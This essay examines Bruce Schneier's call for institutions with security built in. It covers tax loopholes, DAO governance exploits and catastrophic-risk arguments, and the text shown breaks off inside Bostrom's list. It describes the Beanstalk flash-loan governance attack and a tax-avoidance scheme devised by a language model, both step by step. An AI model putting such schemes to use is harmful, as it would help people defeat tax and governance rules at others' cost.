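# Building security and precautions into new institutions against catastrophic technological risk

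## The proposal and its premises

Bruce Schneier is a cryptographer and security technologist who lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School. He has spent most of his career studying how people deliberately make computer systems fail, and in recent years he has applied the same thinking to government. He writes about institutions, the lasting sets of rules and roles through which a group makes and enforces its decisions, such as legislatures, courts, tax codes and regulatory agencies. He argues that existing institutions reward people for abusing them, that modern technology can make the results of abuse catastrophic, and that societies should design new institutions from the start to withstand attack.

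Schneier presented the case on 25 April 2023 in a keynote at the RSA Conference in San Francisco, a large annual meeting of the computer security industry. The programme listed the talk as *Cybersecurity Thinking to Reinvent Democracy*, and the transcript appeared as *Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI* (2023). Near the end, he called for systems of governance "with security and precautions built in". A precaution is a restriction that a society imposes before anyone has shown harm, because waiting for proof could be too harmful. He called the talk a work in progress and a foundation for discussion, so reading it as a blueprint would be unfair.

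### Governance as an information system

Schneier treats any form of government as an information system that turns individuals' beliefs and preferences into group decisions. The group then uses feedback on how well those decisions are working to correct them. The system may count one person's preferences, as in a monarchy, or everyone's, as under majority rule. Information enters through elections, but also through opinion polls, public comments on draft rules, lobbying and protest. Schneier argues that autocracies do worse because they draw on fewer minds and have no reliable way to learn how their policies are going.

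On this view, a constitution is a choice among many possible procedures. Schneier mentions two without endorsing either. Under sortition, a randomly chosen assembly studies an issue and decides it. Under liquid democracy, each person has a vote that they can give to any representative they choose. An attacker could target the inputs, the procedure, or the feedback. Misinformation damages both the inputs and the feedback, so Schneier is less concerned with particular falsehoods than with the incentives to spread them.

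Schneier concedes in the same talk that this picture is incomplete. People form many of their preferences by arguing, learning and bargaining, so those preferences don't exist beforehand to be collected. People also disagree about what a good outcome would be. At a workshop whose notes Schneier published with *Recreating Democracy*, the political philosopher Rob Reich argued that democratic systems exist to referee background disagreement, not to optimise outcomes. If Reich is right, an institution can be working properly while it produces decisions that half the population dislikes, and a bad decision does not prove that somebody has subverted the process.

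In a later essay, *Reimagining Democracy* (2024), Schneier posed the design question as a thought experiment in which all of society has landed on an alien planet and must form a government. The settlers have no constitution and no special interests to protect. Schneier asked whether they would still elect one person per district to a distant legislature. They might instead choose representatives by age or birthday, for terms of ten years or ten days.

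The clean slate has two purposes. The first is impartiality, because people reason better about rules when they cannot tell who will win under them. Voters whose own party has drawn the district boundaries in its favour "kind of like it", as Schneier put it in CyberScoop's *Bruce Schneier gets inside the hacker's mind*, an interview from the weeks after the keynote. The second is to escape what mathematicians call a local maximum. A climber who only steps uphill ends on top of the nearest hill, which may be a low one, and reforms that must each improve on the last can get stuck in the same way. The analogy shows that a better system might be out of reach of small steps, but not that any particular large change would be an improvement.

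The thought experiment grew out of a workshop that Schneier held at Harvard on 7 and 8 December 2022, where forty-eight people, including science fiction writers, pretended to be founding a country. The workshop has met every year since. Yale hosted the fourth, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Reimagining Democracy* (2026), and the organisers' page for the *International Workshop on Reimagining Democracy 2026* lists the fifth for 8 and 9 December 2026 in Toronto.

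### The argument in six steps

In the keynote Schneier numbers three problems and leaves the rest of the reasoning spread through the talk. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Incentives are misaligned. What is best for a person, a firm or a party often differs from what is best for the whole.
2. Misalignment rewards hacking, which means using rules in ways that they permit but that defeat their purpose, to the user's benefit and at others' cost. The people who profit most have the power to block repairs.
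3. Powerful technologies, such as nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and AI, make these failures catastrophic: so harmful that a society, or humanity, could not recover in the usual way.
4. Resources are too constrained for societies to go on absorbing waste and failure.
5. Societies should therefore build new institutions that are secure and precautionary by design.
6. Security experts know things that bear on that design.

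Steps 1 to 4 and step 6 are mainly empirical. Step 5 is a judgement about what societies ought to do, and it does not follow from the earlier steps alone.

**Incentives.** Schneier supports step 1 with the cost of competition: $14.5 billion spent on the 2020 United States elections for president and Congress, and $780 billion a year on advertising worldwide. These figures show that competition is expensive, but not that coordination would be cheaper. For that, he points to Walmart and Amazon as large, centrally planned organisations that do well. This is weak evidence, because both firms operate in a market, where they can use market prices to plan and lose money when they plan badly.

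The step also involves a value judgement, because "best for the whole" presupposes some standard of the common good. Schneier himself asks, "optimal for whom, with respect to what, over what time frame?" He first wonders why there cannot be a game in which everybody wins, but ends by admitting that there cannot. This leaves the modest claim that institutions could narrow the gap between private and common interest. In the 2024 essay, Schneier slightly confuses this claim by equating a government "resistant to trickery" with one in which everyone's interests align. A government could have the first property without the second, just as a bank vault resists thieves without changing what they want.

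**Blocked repairs.** Step 2 relies on the idea of capture, in which an institution serves those it was meant to restrain. Capture is often alleged but rarely proved. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) set a demanding test for regulatory agencies. Anyone who alleges capture should offer a model of the public interest that evidence could overturn, show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively to bring it about.

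In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president, advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, because the older such a commission grew, the more it would take the "business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter, which scholars have often quoted as evidence that industry captured even the earliest national regulators, proves only that one interested observer predicted capture.

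They also distinguish two degrees of capture. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would gain from abolishing the regulation or replacing the agency completely. The agencies that their contributors examined, most of them American, were far from completely captured. This matters for Schneier's claim that repair is becoming "increasingly impossible", because starting over is the right remedy for strong capture but probably the wrong one for weak capture.

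**Catastrophe.** The idea of governance as an information system becomes useful at step 3. Correction by feedback works only if the group notices a failure, survives it and can still act. A large enough catastrophe breaks the loop because there may be no second attempt. Schneier argues that governments could be reactive in the past because the damage one person could do was limited. He told CyberScoop that the East India Company, bad as it was, could not have destroyed the species.

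Safety is protection against accidents, while security is protection against adversaries, who can hide the failures they cause. In *Why Computers Are Insecure*, Schneier (1999) explains the difference using a phrase from Ross Anderson, a fellow security engineer. Safety engineers program Murphy's computer, in which things go wrong at random, while security engineers program Satan's computer, in which an intelligent and malicious opponent forces faults at the worst time and in the worst way.

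Deliberate attack upsets ordinary calculations of risk. Suppose a plant has two independent valves, each of which fails on one day in a thousand. By chance alone, both will fail on about one day in a million. But a saboteur who has learned to jam one valve can jam the other on the same day, so multiplying the two probabilities no longer gives the chance that both fail. Trial and error also becomes less useful. Schneier observes that the owner of an encrypted telephone can make calls all day and confirm that it works without learning whether it is secure.

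The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) warns in its glossary that there is no exact distinction between safety and security. It ties security to intentional acts but applies safety to harm from radiation "whatever the cause", and it lists access controls among the measures that concern both. An institution for dangerous technology needs both kinds of protection, but Schneier's argument is mostly about protection against adversaries.

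**Scarcity.** Step 4 is the least developed. It is not among Schneier's three numbered problems but comes from his remarks on growth. He says that people tolerate some waste while the pie is growing, but that once resources are scarce and expensive, growing it can cost more than the growth is worth. That may be true, but scarcity also counts against protection, which uses resources too. In the same talk, Schneier says that enforced compliance is expensive and becoming more so.

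### From diagnosis to redesign

Someone could accept all four of these steps and still reject step 5, because the inference needs two more premises. The first is a value premise that avoiding catastrophe matters enough to justify giving up some freedom, money and speed for precautions. The second is that redesigning institutions works better than repairing them, which critics at Schneier's own workshops challenged.

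At the 2024 meeting, summarised in *Third Interdisciplinary Workshop on Reimagining Democracy (IWORD 2024)* (Schneier, 2025), the historian Ada Palmer argued that all political systems wear down over time, so comparing a proposed system with an existing one is like comparing a new fridge with a battered old one. She said the fair comparison is with the new fridge after decades of use, and designers should plan for when it starts to leak. A participant in the first workshop wanted "piecemeal democratic engineering", with no grand plan and constant iteration.

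Schneier's early work lends the critics some support. Schneier wrote in 1999 that a security review of version 1.0 of a program reveals little about the security of version 1.1, and that more complex systems have more security bugs. A new constitution is like version 1.0 of a very complex program. Use has at least exposed many of an old constitution's vulnerabilities (the gaps and ambiguities that make hacks possible), even where nobody has closed them.

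His best reply is step 2, that repair fails because the powerful block it. But people who can block a small repair can presumably also block or distort a wholesale replacement, so step 2 casts doubt on redesign as well as supporting it.

Much of this difficulty goes away if the proposal is read more mildly, as a claim that new agencies, licensing schemes and treaties should have security built in from the beginning. That claim is smaller than the keynote's rhetoric suggests and much easier to defend. Schneier grants that nobody can start from scratch, and hopes that blue-sky thinking will yield ideas to "bring back to reality". Legislatures create new institutions all the time, and new technologies give them fresh reasons to. Building security into these institutions does not require anyone to replace democracy.

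A modest test of Step 6 is to apply the security trade's basic tool, the threat model, to the proposal itself. A threat model is a statement of what is to be protected and at what cost, who might attack it, and what abilities they have. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* reduces the exercise to four questions: what the system is, how it could fail, what its designers will do about those failures, and whether their answer was good enough. The method in Schneier's book *Beyond Fear* adds two that designers of institutions tend to skip: what new risks the protection creates and what trade-offs it imposes.

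By this standard the keynote is underspecified. Schneier considers at least three opponents: the wealthy taxpayer who stays within the rules, the bad actor who breaks them, and the lone individual who could use synthetic biology to harm everyone. Because their abilities differ, a defence against one may not work against another. He also wants to protect the will of the people and the survival of society, which can conflict, since a majority may vote for something reckless.

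An insider is someone who can do harm by using access that the institution has granted. The IAEA stresses that having this access makes someone an insider, even if they have no wish to do harm, and it recognises an "unwitting insider" whom an outside adversary exploits without the person's knowledge. In government, insiders include legislators, inspectors, judges and whoever operates the new safeguards. A design that assumes its operators are trustworthy leaves insiders out of its threat model.

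### What Schneier leaves out

Schneier acknowledges several omissions. He does not say what the new political and economic systems should look like, and he doubts that anyone can rebuild democracy without also rebuilding capitalism. He wants governance that can close a loophole as soon as someone exploits it, but he does not say who would have the authority to do so, and he notes that people can hack this agility too. He also does not address rights and responsibilities, or what a majority should never be allowed to decide. He briefly mentions a trilemma associated with Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, which holds that no system can be secure, distributed and scalable at once. If this applies to governments, some of the properties Schneier wants cannot be combined.

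The largest omission is how to get from existing institutions to new ones. Schneier says he has not given this "a moment's thought", and adds that incentives, hacking and power would shape any transition too. The problem is worse than an ordinary loophole because the people who draft a founding document are insiders with wider access to it than anyone will have again, and a flaw they plant can outlast them by centuries. Drafters on Earth would also have parties, employers and fortunes, interests that the alien-planet premise leaves out.

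CyberScoop asked Schneier how people can worry about security problems before they become problems. He answered that he had spent his career on that question and had concluded "we can't". He said Americans ignored terrorism until the attacks of 11 September 2001 and then talked about nothing else. If he is right, people will tend to have the political will to build precautionary institutions just after a disaster, when the drafters are frightened and in a hurry. That would be too late for the very worst disasters.

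## How rules are hacked and repaired

Much of Schneier's argument depends on the claim that powerful people exploit the rules and then block the repairs. We can check this claim against the long record of tax law and legislatures, and against the shorter record of organisations whose rules are software, where exploits have caused large financial losses.

### What counts as a hack

*The Coming AI Hackers* (Schneier, 2021) defines a hack as something that a system allows but that its designers neither intended nor anticipated. Schneier counts gerrymandering, or drawing district boundaries to favour one's own party, as a hack, even though American politicians have done it for more than two centuries and anyone who writes districting rules today expects it. Whether something defeats the purpose of the rules is therefore a better test of a hack than whether it surprises their designers.

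The rest of the vocabulary comes from software. A bug is any mistake in the rules, and it is a vulnerability only if somebody can benefit from it. An exploit is a method for doing so. In tax, a loophole is a vulnerability and an avoidance scheme is an exploit. A patch closes the vulnerability by changing the rules or how officials and courts read them. Schneier's example of a bug that isn't a vulnerability is a drafting error in the 2017 US tax law, which left some bereaved military families with unexpected tax bills of $10,000 or more. Nobody could use the error to pay less.

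Law-breaking differs from hacking because the rules forbid it. Volkswagen programmed its cars to recognise an emissions test and run their full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, they emitted up to forty times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Schneier discusses this case alongside examples of hacking, but it was cheating. Corruption also breaks rules, usually those of an office, as when an inspector takes money to sign a certificate.

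A tax break that a lobbyist gets a legislator to slip into a bill is harder to classify as a hack. Schneier compares it to a backdoor, which a programmer plants in software for later use. But the clients who then claim the break are using the tax code as its drafters intended, so if there is a hack, it is of the legislative process.

An ordinary tax deduction is not a hack. Someone who gives $1,000 to charity and deducts it pays less tax, and other taxpayers make up the difference, but the legislature offered the deduction to encourage such gifts.

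The filibuster, in which a minority blocks a bill by prolonging debate, began as a hack. Schneier (2023), in *The Big Idea*, credits it to the Roman senator Cato the Younger in 60 BCE. Senators were allowed to speak at length, presumably to persuade each other, and Cato used this right to prevent a vote. The modern American version is harder to classify because the US Senate wrote the practice into its own rules. From 1975 those rules required sixty votes to end debate on most bills, and for decades each party kept that requirement when it held the majority. A hack that an institution knowingly adopts becomes an ordinary rule, which may be good or bad.

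### The Roth IRA

The Roth individual retirement account (IRA) is a harder case for the definition. Congress created it in 1997 for people whom its sponsor, Senator William Roth, called "hard-working, middle-class Americans". Savers put in money they have already paid tax on, and they owe no tax on the growth if they leave it alone until age 59½. To keep the rich out, the law excluded single people who earned more than $110,000 and capped contributions at $2,000 a year.

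In 2021 the news organisation ProPublica reported, from confidential tax records, that Peter Thiel, a founder of the payments company PayPal, had used his account to buy 1.7 million founder's shares in January 1999. He paid $1,700, a tenth of a cent per share. He earned $73,263 that year, well within the limit. He made no further contributions after 1999, but the account grew to $28.5 million by the end of 2002, after eBay had bought PayPal, and to $5 billion by 2019. The law was vulnerable because it capped the dollars going in, while founders can buy shares before any market has priced them.

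Schneier (2023), in *What Peter Thiel and the 'Pudding Guy' revealed*, wrote that Thiel did this "entirely legally", which seems too confident. Investors may not use an IRA to buy assets for less than their true value, and PayPal later disclosed that it had sold those shares "below fair value". Victor Fleischer, a tax law professor who read the filing for ProPublica, said that buying shares at such a discount with a Roth would be indefensible, but the founder of the firm that held the account called the purchase "very legitimate". The Internal Revenue Service began an audit of Thiel in 2011 and closed it years later with no extra tax due, though the records do not show whether the auditors looked at the Roth. Thiel did not answer ProPublica's questions. The purchase was a hack if the price was fair, and otherwise a violation of rules that nobody enforced.

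### When people dispute the purpose

The definition assumes that rules have a known purpose, but people often disagree about that purpose. Schneier admits that his definition is subjective. Hundreds of legislators may vote for the same text for different reasons, and whoever loses under a rule will be tempted to call the winner's use of it a hack.

This objection is strong, but it applies more to some cases than others. Sometimes a rule's text shows its purpose, because it sets a limit that would be pointless if people could get around it. A $2,000 cap on contributions would make no sense if the aim were to let a few people shelter billions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, concluded in 2014 that the giant accounts stood "in contrast to Congress's aim". The purpose is less clear with gerrymandering, because many American states leave districting to politicians,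 who can say that political control was always part of the design.

When a rule's text contains no such limit, calling something a hack takes a side in a political argument. A body with the power to close hacks quickly would take that side on everyone's behalf.

### Why repairs get blocked

Carried interest is Schneier's favourite example of a blocked patch, and also a good example of a disputed purpose. It is the share of a fund's profits, often 20%, that managers of private equity and venture capital funds receive as part of their pay. If the fund has held an investment for more than three years, the manager's share counts as a long-term capital gain (*Carried interest reform returns to Congress*, a 2026 briefing by the law firm DLA Piper). The top tax rate on such gains is 20%, compared with 37% on ordinary income, according to NOTUS's *Trump Wanted to Close This Wall Street Tax Loophole*.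 At those rates, a manager saves $1.7 million in tax on $10 million of carried interest.

Critics say that fund managers use carried interest to pass off wages as investment gains, while defenders say that the managers should pay the same tax rate as their investors. Garrett Watson of the Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, calls it "a legit gray area" in the Washington Examiner's *Carried interest*. Congress also considered the rule in 2017 and kept the advantage, but lengthened the required holding period from one year to three. Carried interest may therefore not be a hack, but it is still a clear case of a repair that keeps failing, since politicians of both parties have promised one for years.

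Congress has debated how to tax carried interest since 2007, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Carried Interest Tax Hike Would Barely Dent Federal Debt, Analysis Finds*, and Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden all wanted a change. In 2022 Democrats removed a change from the Inflation Reduction Act because Senator Kyrsten Sinema would not support the bill otherwise. In 2025 Trump asked for a change again, and the House tax committee discussed the idea and dropped it. Three senators introduced a new bill in April 2026. In September, *Private equity faces challenge from Warren's revived Stop Wall Street Looting Act* (Almazora, 2026) reported another attempt.

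Fund managers have a stronger incentive to defend the tax treatment of carried interest than other Americans have to oppose it. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation, calculated in 2024 that taxing carried interest as ordinary income would raise $13 billion over ten years. That is about $4 a year for each American, while the savings go to a small number of fund managers. The campaign group Accountable.US counted nearly $7 million of industry lobbying around the 2025 tax bill. Even if all of it was spent on carried interest, it would equal about two days of the tax savings.

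These sums are rough because taxpayers do not report carried interest on a separate line. Axios' *The carried interest taxation debate just changed* (2026) reports ten-year estimates ranging from $6.1 billion to the $100 billion or more that Yale's Budget Lab calculated. Even on the lowest estimate, the lobbying would have paid for itself within five days. The economist Mancur Olson described this pattern in 1965, when he argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Defenders of a loophole also have an easier job because they need to stop a patch only once, while its supporters must get it through committees, two chambers and the president.

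None of this proves capture in Carpenter and Moss's demanding sense. Members of the House committee gave NOTUS reasons for leaving the rule alone. Kevin Hern described private equity as America's answer to Chinese state investment, and Aaron Bean worried about "innocent bystanders" among small businesses. They may have believed these arguments, and lobbyists sometimes win by persuading people.

Attempts to repair the Roth rules went much the same way. In 2016 Senator Ron Wyden drafted a bill that would have required owners of Roth accounts above $5 million to withdraw money. As ProPublica reported, it would also have stripped the tax benefits from any IRA that bought an asset below its market value. Wyden never introduced the bill, because the Republicans who controlled the Senate opposed it. Congress had already made the vulnerability larger by letting people of any income convert traditional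 retirement accounts into Roths from 2010. Conversion triggers a one-time tax immediately but loses revenue later, so the change counted as raising money under Congress's short-term budget rules, which arguably made it a hack by Congress of its own rules.

A patch can also add complexity, and with it new bugs. The April 2026 bill would tax fund managers every year on income they are deemed to have earned. Suppose investors put $100 million into a fund and the manager is entitled to 20% of the profits. The bill would multiply 20% of the capital, or $20 million, by a corporate bond yield plus nine percentage points. With a yield of 5%, the manager would report $2.8 million of income that year even if the fund had earned nothing, and would get a matching capital loss to use later. The drafters also had to cover contracts that imitate carried interest, because they expected fund managers to switch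 to them.

### When the rules are software

In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), members vote with digital tokens and a program on a blockchain carries out the result. Nobody interprets the rules. Whatever the program will execute, the rules permit, at least as far as the program is concerned. (Courts may take another view.)

Beanstalk was a DAO that issued a digital currency meant to stay at one dollar. Members received votes in proportion to the assets they deposited. An emergency provision let a two-thirds majority immediately carry out a proposal submitted at least a day earlier.

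On 16 April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal to transfer Beanstalk's assets to the attacker's account, along with another to donate $250,000 to Ukraine. The next day the attacker borrowed about $1 billion through flash loans. A flash loan lasts for a single transaction, and if the borrower hasn't repaid it by the end, the program cancels the whole transaction, so the lender needs no collateral. The attacker deposited the borrowed money in Beanstalk, received more than two-thirds of the votes in return, passed the proposal, took the assets and repaid the loans, all within one transaction. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept roughly $76 million.

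Each rule made sense on its own. Voting power depended on deposits because depositors had the most to lose, and the emergency clause let members fix faults quickly. But a flash borrower must repay the loan within the same transaction, and has nothing at stake after that. Any delay between the vote and its execution would therefore have defeated the attack, as would counting only the votes that members held before the proposal appeared. Many DAOs now use both defences. When Beanstalk reopened in August 2022, it went further and replaced automatic execution with approval by a group of keyholders, although it had been built to avoid relying on trusted officials.

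Delaying a proposal's execution after a vote is less effective against someone who can afford to keep their votes through the delay. In July 2024 a group led by a trader known as Humpy won a vote in Compound, a DAO that runs a lending service. The proposal would have moved about $24 million of Compound's tokens into a product the group had created. It passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636 on a Sunday, after earlier attempts had failed. Critics called it an attack, and the group replied that it had won a vote. Compound's program imposed a two-day wait before execution. The wait did not resolve that dispute, but it gave the losing side time to negotiate before the tokens moved, and Humpy withdrew the proposal.

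### Machines that look for loopholes

Finding a new tax loophole takes highly paid specialists many hours, which has probably limited the number of hacks. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, tested whether large language models could do this work. They assembled 36 known American tax strategies, 29 of them from an IRS register of suspect transactions. A tax lawyer spent at least nine hours on each, writing out the relevant law, the steps of the scheme and a legal analysis of why it might work. The analyses contained 193 steps in total.

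The researchers asked the models whether each step was correct and whether it was at least viable. A viable strategy has enough legal support that the taxpayer may avoid penalties, even if a court would reject it. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 rated all 193 steps viable, and Google's Gemini 2.5 rated 185 viable. These results are less impressive because the researchers had already revised the analyses to meet the models' objections. The same models rated between 157 and 170 steps correct. Many real strategies are viable without being clearly correct and survive because nobody audits them, so whether the rules "permit" a scheme may be unknown until a court decides.

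The researchers then broke each of the 36 strategies by replacing one step so that the scheme could not work. A competent tax lawyer would have called none of them viable, but o3 accepted 12, Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Claude 4 accepted 20. None of the three models judged any broken strategy to be correct, but only because the researchers had reworded the sabotaged steps until none of the models did.

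In another test, the models had to invent whole strategies from the legal texts, the background facts and the goal. The expert gave full marks to 11 of the 36 strategies from o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model, and to 7 from Claude 3.5. One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new and relies on a common trust fund, which pools several parties' investments, and a straddle, a pair of bets in which one side gains what the other loses.

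Suppose a taxpayer owns 90% of a fund that holds two offsetting bets, one of which loses $100 while the other gains $100. The fund closes the losing bet first, so the taxpayer reports a $90 loss. The other members then pay in more money until the taxpayer's share falls to 10%. Later in the same tax year, the fund closes the winning bet, and the taxpayer reports a $10 gain. The fund has lost nothing overall, yet the taxpayer reports a net loss of $80. Congress had restricted offsetting bets of this kind, known as straddles, but closing both in the same year avoids the restriction. The researchers searched court decisions and IRS documents for a precedent and found none.

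Developers have since far surpassed all of these models, so the scores are best read as a lower bound on what current models can do. The 2026 evidence comes mostly from software. Schneier's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* reported in May that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. Schneier expects such models to be equally good at finding tax loopholes. He is "confident" that the big investment banks are already secretly trying to use them this way, but offers no evidence for this. A machine can test a software attack by running the program, but a tax scheme works only if officials and judges accept it. Schneier says lawyers and accountants will do the checking, which seems right and would make the process slower than in software.

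Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, simulated the taxpayer instead. They translated a selection of American, European and Bermudian rules into code. The taxpayer was a multinational with a patent. It could found subsidiaries, license the patent to them or transfer it. Its revenues were fixed in four countries, from $700 million in the United States to $30 million in Ireland. A search program tried many sequences of moves and calculated the after-tax profit from each.

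Every structure that traded in all four countries did the same real business, so well-made tax laws should have left them with nearly equal profits. Instead, the profits clustered at distinct levels, and the most profitable plans relied heavily on two Dutch provisions about low-tax jurisdictions. A second program, which learns rules from examples, then identified the pattern, in which an Irish company managed from Bermuda licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it to the others. This is the core of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", which multinationals used from about 2000 to 2020.

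The simulation partly avoids the problem of disputed purposes, because very different tax bills for the same business are a warning sign whatever the legislature intended. But the researchers knew which scheme they were looking for and chose the laws to fit it, and the language models they tried were poor at translating new rules into code. Finding an unknown loophole in a whole tax code would be much harder.

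### Faster repair

Keeping a hack is sometimes better than repairing the rule. Ice hockey kept the curved stick, though Formula One banned six-wheeled cars. Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* notes that administrators may formally adopt a hack that benefits a system's users. Schneier sees this as one way rules evolve, and adds that the powerful often decide which hacks stay.

When a hack does need closing, software companies can issue a patch in days, while countries usually take years to amend a tax code. Congress took two years to repeal the mistaken provision that hurt military families, even though nobody defended it. The repeal came in December 2019, although Schneier wrote in 2021 that Congress had still not fixed the error.

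Officials can move faster when they only need to interpret the law. The 2017 tax law capped the property tax deduction starting in 2018, and some homeowners tried to pay their 2018 bills before the new year. On 27 December 2017, days after the law passed, the IRS announced that a payment would be deductible only if the local authority had also assessed the tax in 2017, which ruled out most of the early payments.

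A general anti-avoidance rule is meant to close loopholes that nobody has found yet. It allows tax authorities and courts to disregard an arrangement that fits the text of the law but abuses it. Britain's rule, enacted in 2013, covers arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. In 2010 Congress wrote a similar judicial doctrine into American law. Where it applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's position apart from tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving tax. The straddle that o1-preview devised might well fail this test, since the two bets cancel out. Thiel's purchase would probably pass, because he bought part of a real company. The doctrine can't be used against carried interest, because Congress itself set the conditions for the lower rate.

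Lawyers reasonably object that such rules damage legal certainty, because people arrange their affairs around the published text. If officials can later override its plain meaning, they come close to taxing at their own discretion. Frequent patches cause a milder version of this problem, because people can't plan around rules that change every month.

The British rule answers the objection with procedural safeguards. The tax authority has the burden of proof and must consult an independent panel before it applies the rule. The rule does not reach arrangements that a reasonable person could defend. A fast patch can also be limited to what people do after its announcement, so that nobody is penalized for relying on the old text. The first users of a loophole then keep their gains. A treasury can accept that, but a regulator of dangerous pathogens may not be able to, because even the first use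 of a loophole could be catastrophic.

When an interest group can block the repair of a rule, an expiry clause helps because the rule lapses unless the legislature renews it. If the lower tax rate on carried interest lapsed every five years, the investment industry would have to win a vote each time to keep it, rather than just block a repeal. But legislatures often renew laws without much thought. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, put expiry dates on sixteen surveillance provisions, and in 2006 Congress made fourteen of them permanent. Expiry dates also weaken protective rules. The federal programme that set security standards for high-risk chemical plants lapsed in July 2023 because Congress failed to renew it. Expiry dates therefore suit privileges and emergency powers better than safeguards.

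Loopholes would be easier to fix if they were found before a bill becomes law. In his 2021 essay, Schneier suggested that a legislator, a watchdog or a reporter could have an AI system search a bill for loopholes and publish what it found, much as a red team attacks a computer network to protect it. Fratrič and colleagues propose a public database of such results.

Testing a bill for loopholes requires its text to stay unchanged for long enough to test. The 2017 tax law went to a vote with handwritten passages and no time for proofreading, so a fixed interval between the final text and the vote may matter as much as the software. Publishing loopholes also helps attackers if the legislature does not act. Blair-Stanek and colleagues released only 5 of their 36 strategies to the public and shared the full set with IRS researchers. If someone put a loophole into the bill on purpose, exposing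 it may not be enough to get it removed.

The quickest repair is an emergency power, which lets someone act first and justify it later. The attacker at Beanstalk used the emergency clause, which was dangerous both because it was fast and because it let a majority do anything, including give everything away. If the clause had only allowed a freeze on transactions for a few days, the attacker could not have used it to steal anything, although a hijacker could still do damage with a freeze.

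In national governments, the more common problem is that emergencies do not end. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 let Congress end a president's declared emergency by a vote of both houses, which the president could not veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in another case that Congress could not bypass the president in this way. Since then, Congress has in practice needed two-thirds of both houses to end an emergency over the president's veto. In 2019 Congress voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued.

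The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed the opposite default in 2004. Under his scheme, emergency powers lapse every two months unless the legislature renews them, and each renewal needs a larger majority, rising to 80%, so a leader who wants to keep the powers has to win over more and more opponents. The scheme would do little against a hijacker who needs the powers for only a few hours, so the law would also have to limit what anyone can do with them while they last.

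## How much harm one failure can do

The hacks described so far cost money, and their victims recovered. Even Beanstalk reopened after four months. A society can take its time repairing its rules as long as each failure leaves it able to repair them. Schneier's third premise is that technology is removing this safety margin. In the keynote, he described a mismatch between systems of governance and "our power level".

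Schneier called existing systems reactive and rights-based. People may do what they like unless a law forbids it, and the state mostly acts after someone causes harm. That was tolerable while one person could do only limited damage. Some activities, such as flying an airliner or selling a new drug, already require permission first. He asked what happens when a large share of jobs become as dangerous to others as a pilot's.

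### Punishment after the fact

Schneier had made much the same argument ten years earlier, in his March 2013 essay *When Technology Overtakes Security*. People may own baseball bats, and the police arrest anyone who uses one in a riot. This works only if society can tolerate the occasional riot. When it can't, governments try to prevent the harm by watching people or keeping dangerous things away from them. Schneier thought both methods stop amateurs better than professionals. He also expected attackers to benefit from new technology before defenders, because attackers adapt faster and ignore the law, and because destroying something is easier than protecting it.

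Punishment also fails to deter people who don't care what happens to them. Schneier concluded that the chance of some member destroying the whole group approaches certainty as the group grows and as it gets easier for one member to do it. On a connected planet the group is everyone, so the safety of people in well-governed countries depends on how well the worst-governed countries control their citizens.

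Schneier expected future technology to make hobbyists capable of mass murder "sooner or later", but gave no date. He called it ridiculous, though, to describe terrorism as an existential threat to a country where more people die in car crashes each month than died on 11 September 2001.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (somewhat harmful, or mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has invented one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and inventions cannot be undone.

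To illustrate a black ball, Bostrom imagined that any science student could have set off a nuclear explosion with household materials. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In Bostrom's scenario, the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the chain reaction in 1933, could not have persuaded colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. Bostrom thought that the secret would eventually leak even if nuclear physics were banned, and that governments could not confiscate materials that are everywhere.

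His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three parts:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to prevent almost every act that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
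- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, which is now more than 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom distinguishes four ways to get there:

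- Type 1 ("easy nukes"): a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will probably bring about devastation.
- Type 2a ("safe first strike"): powerful actors are able to cause devastation and have an incentive to do it. In the Cold War, neither side could expect to destroy all of the other's missile submarines. If they had been easy to track, each side might have hurried to strike first.
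- Type 2b ("worse global warming"): a great many people each gain from doing slightly damaging things that add up to devastation. If the climate were several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, ordinary industry and transport could have heated the planet by 15 or 20°C.
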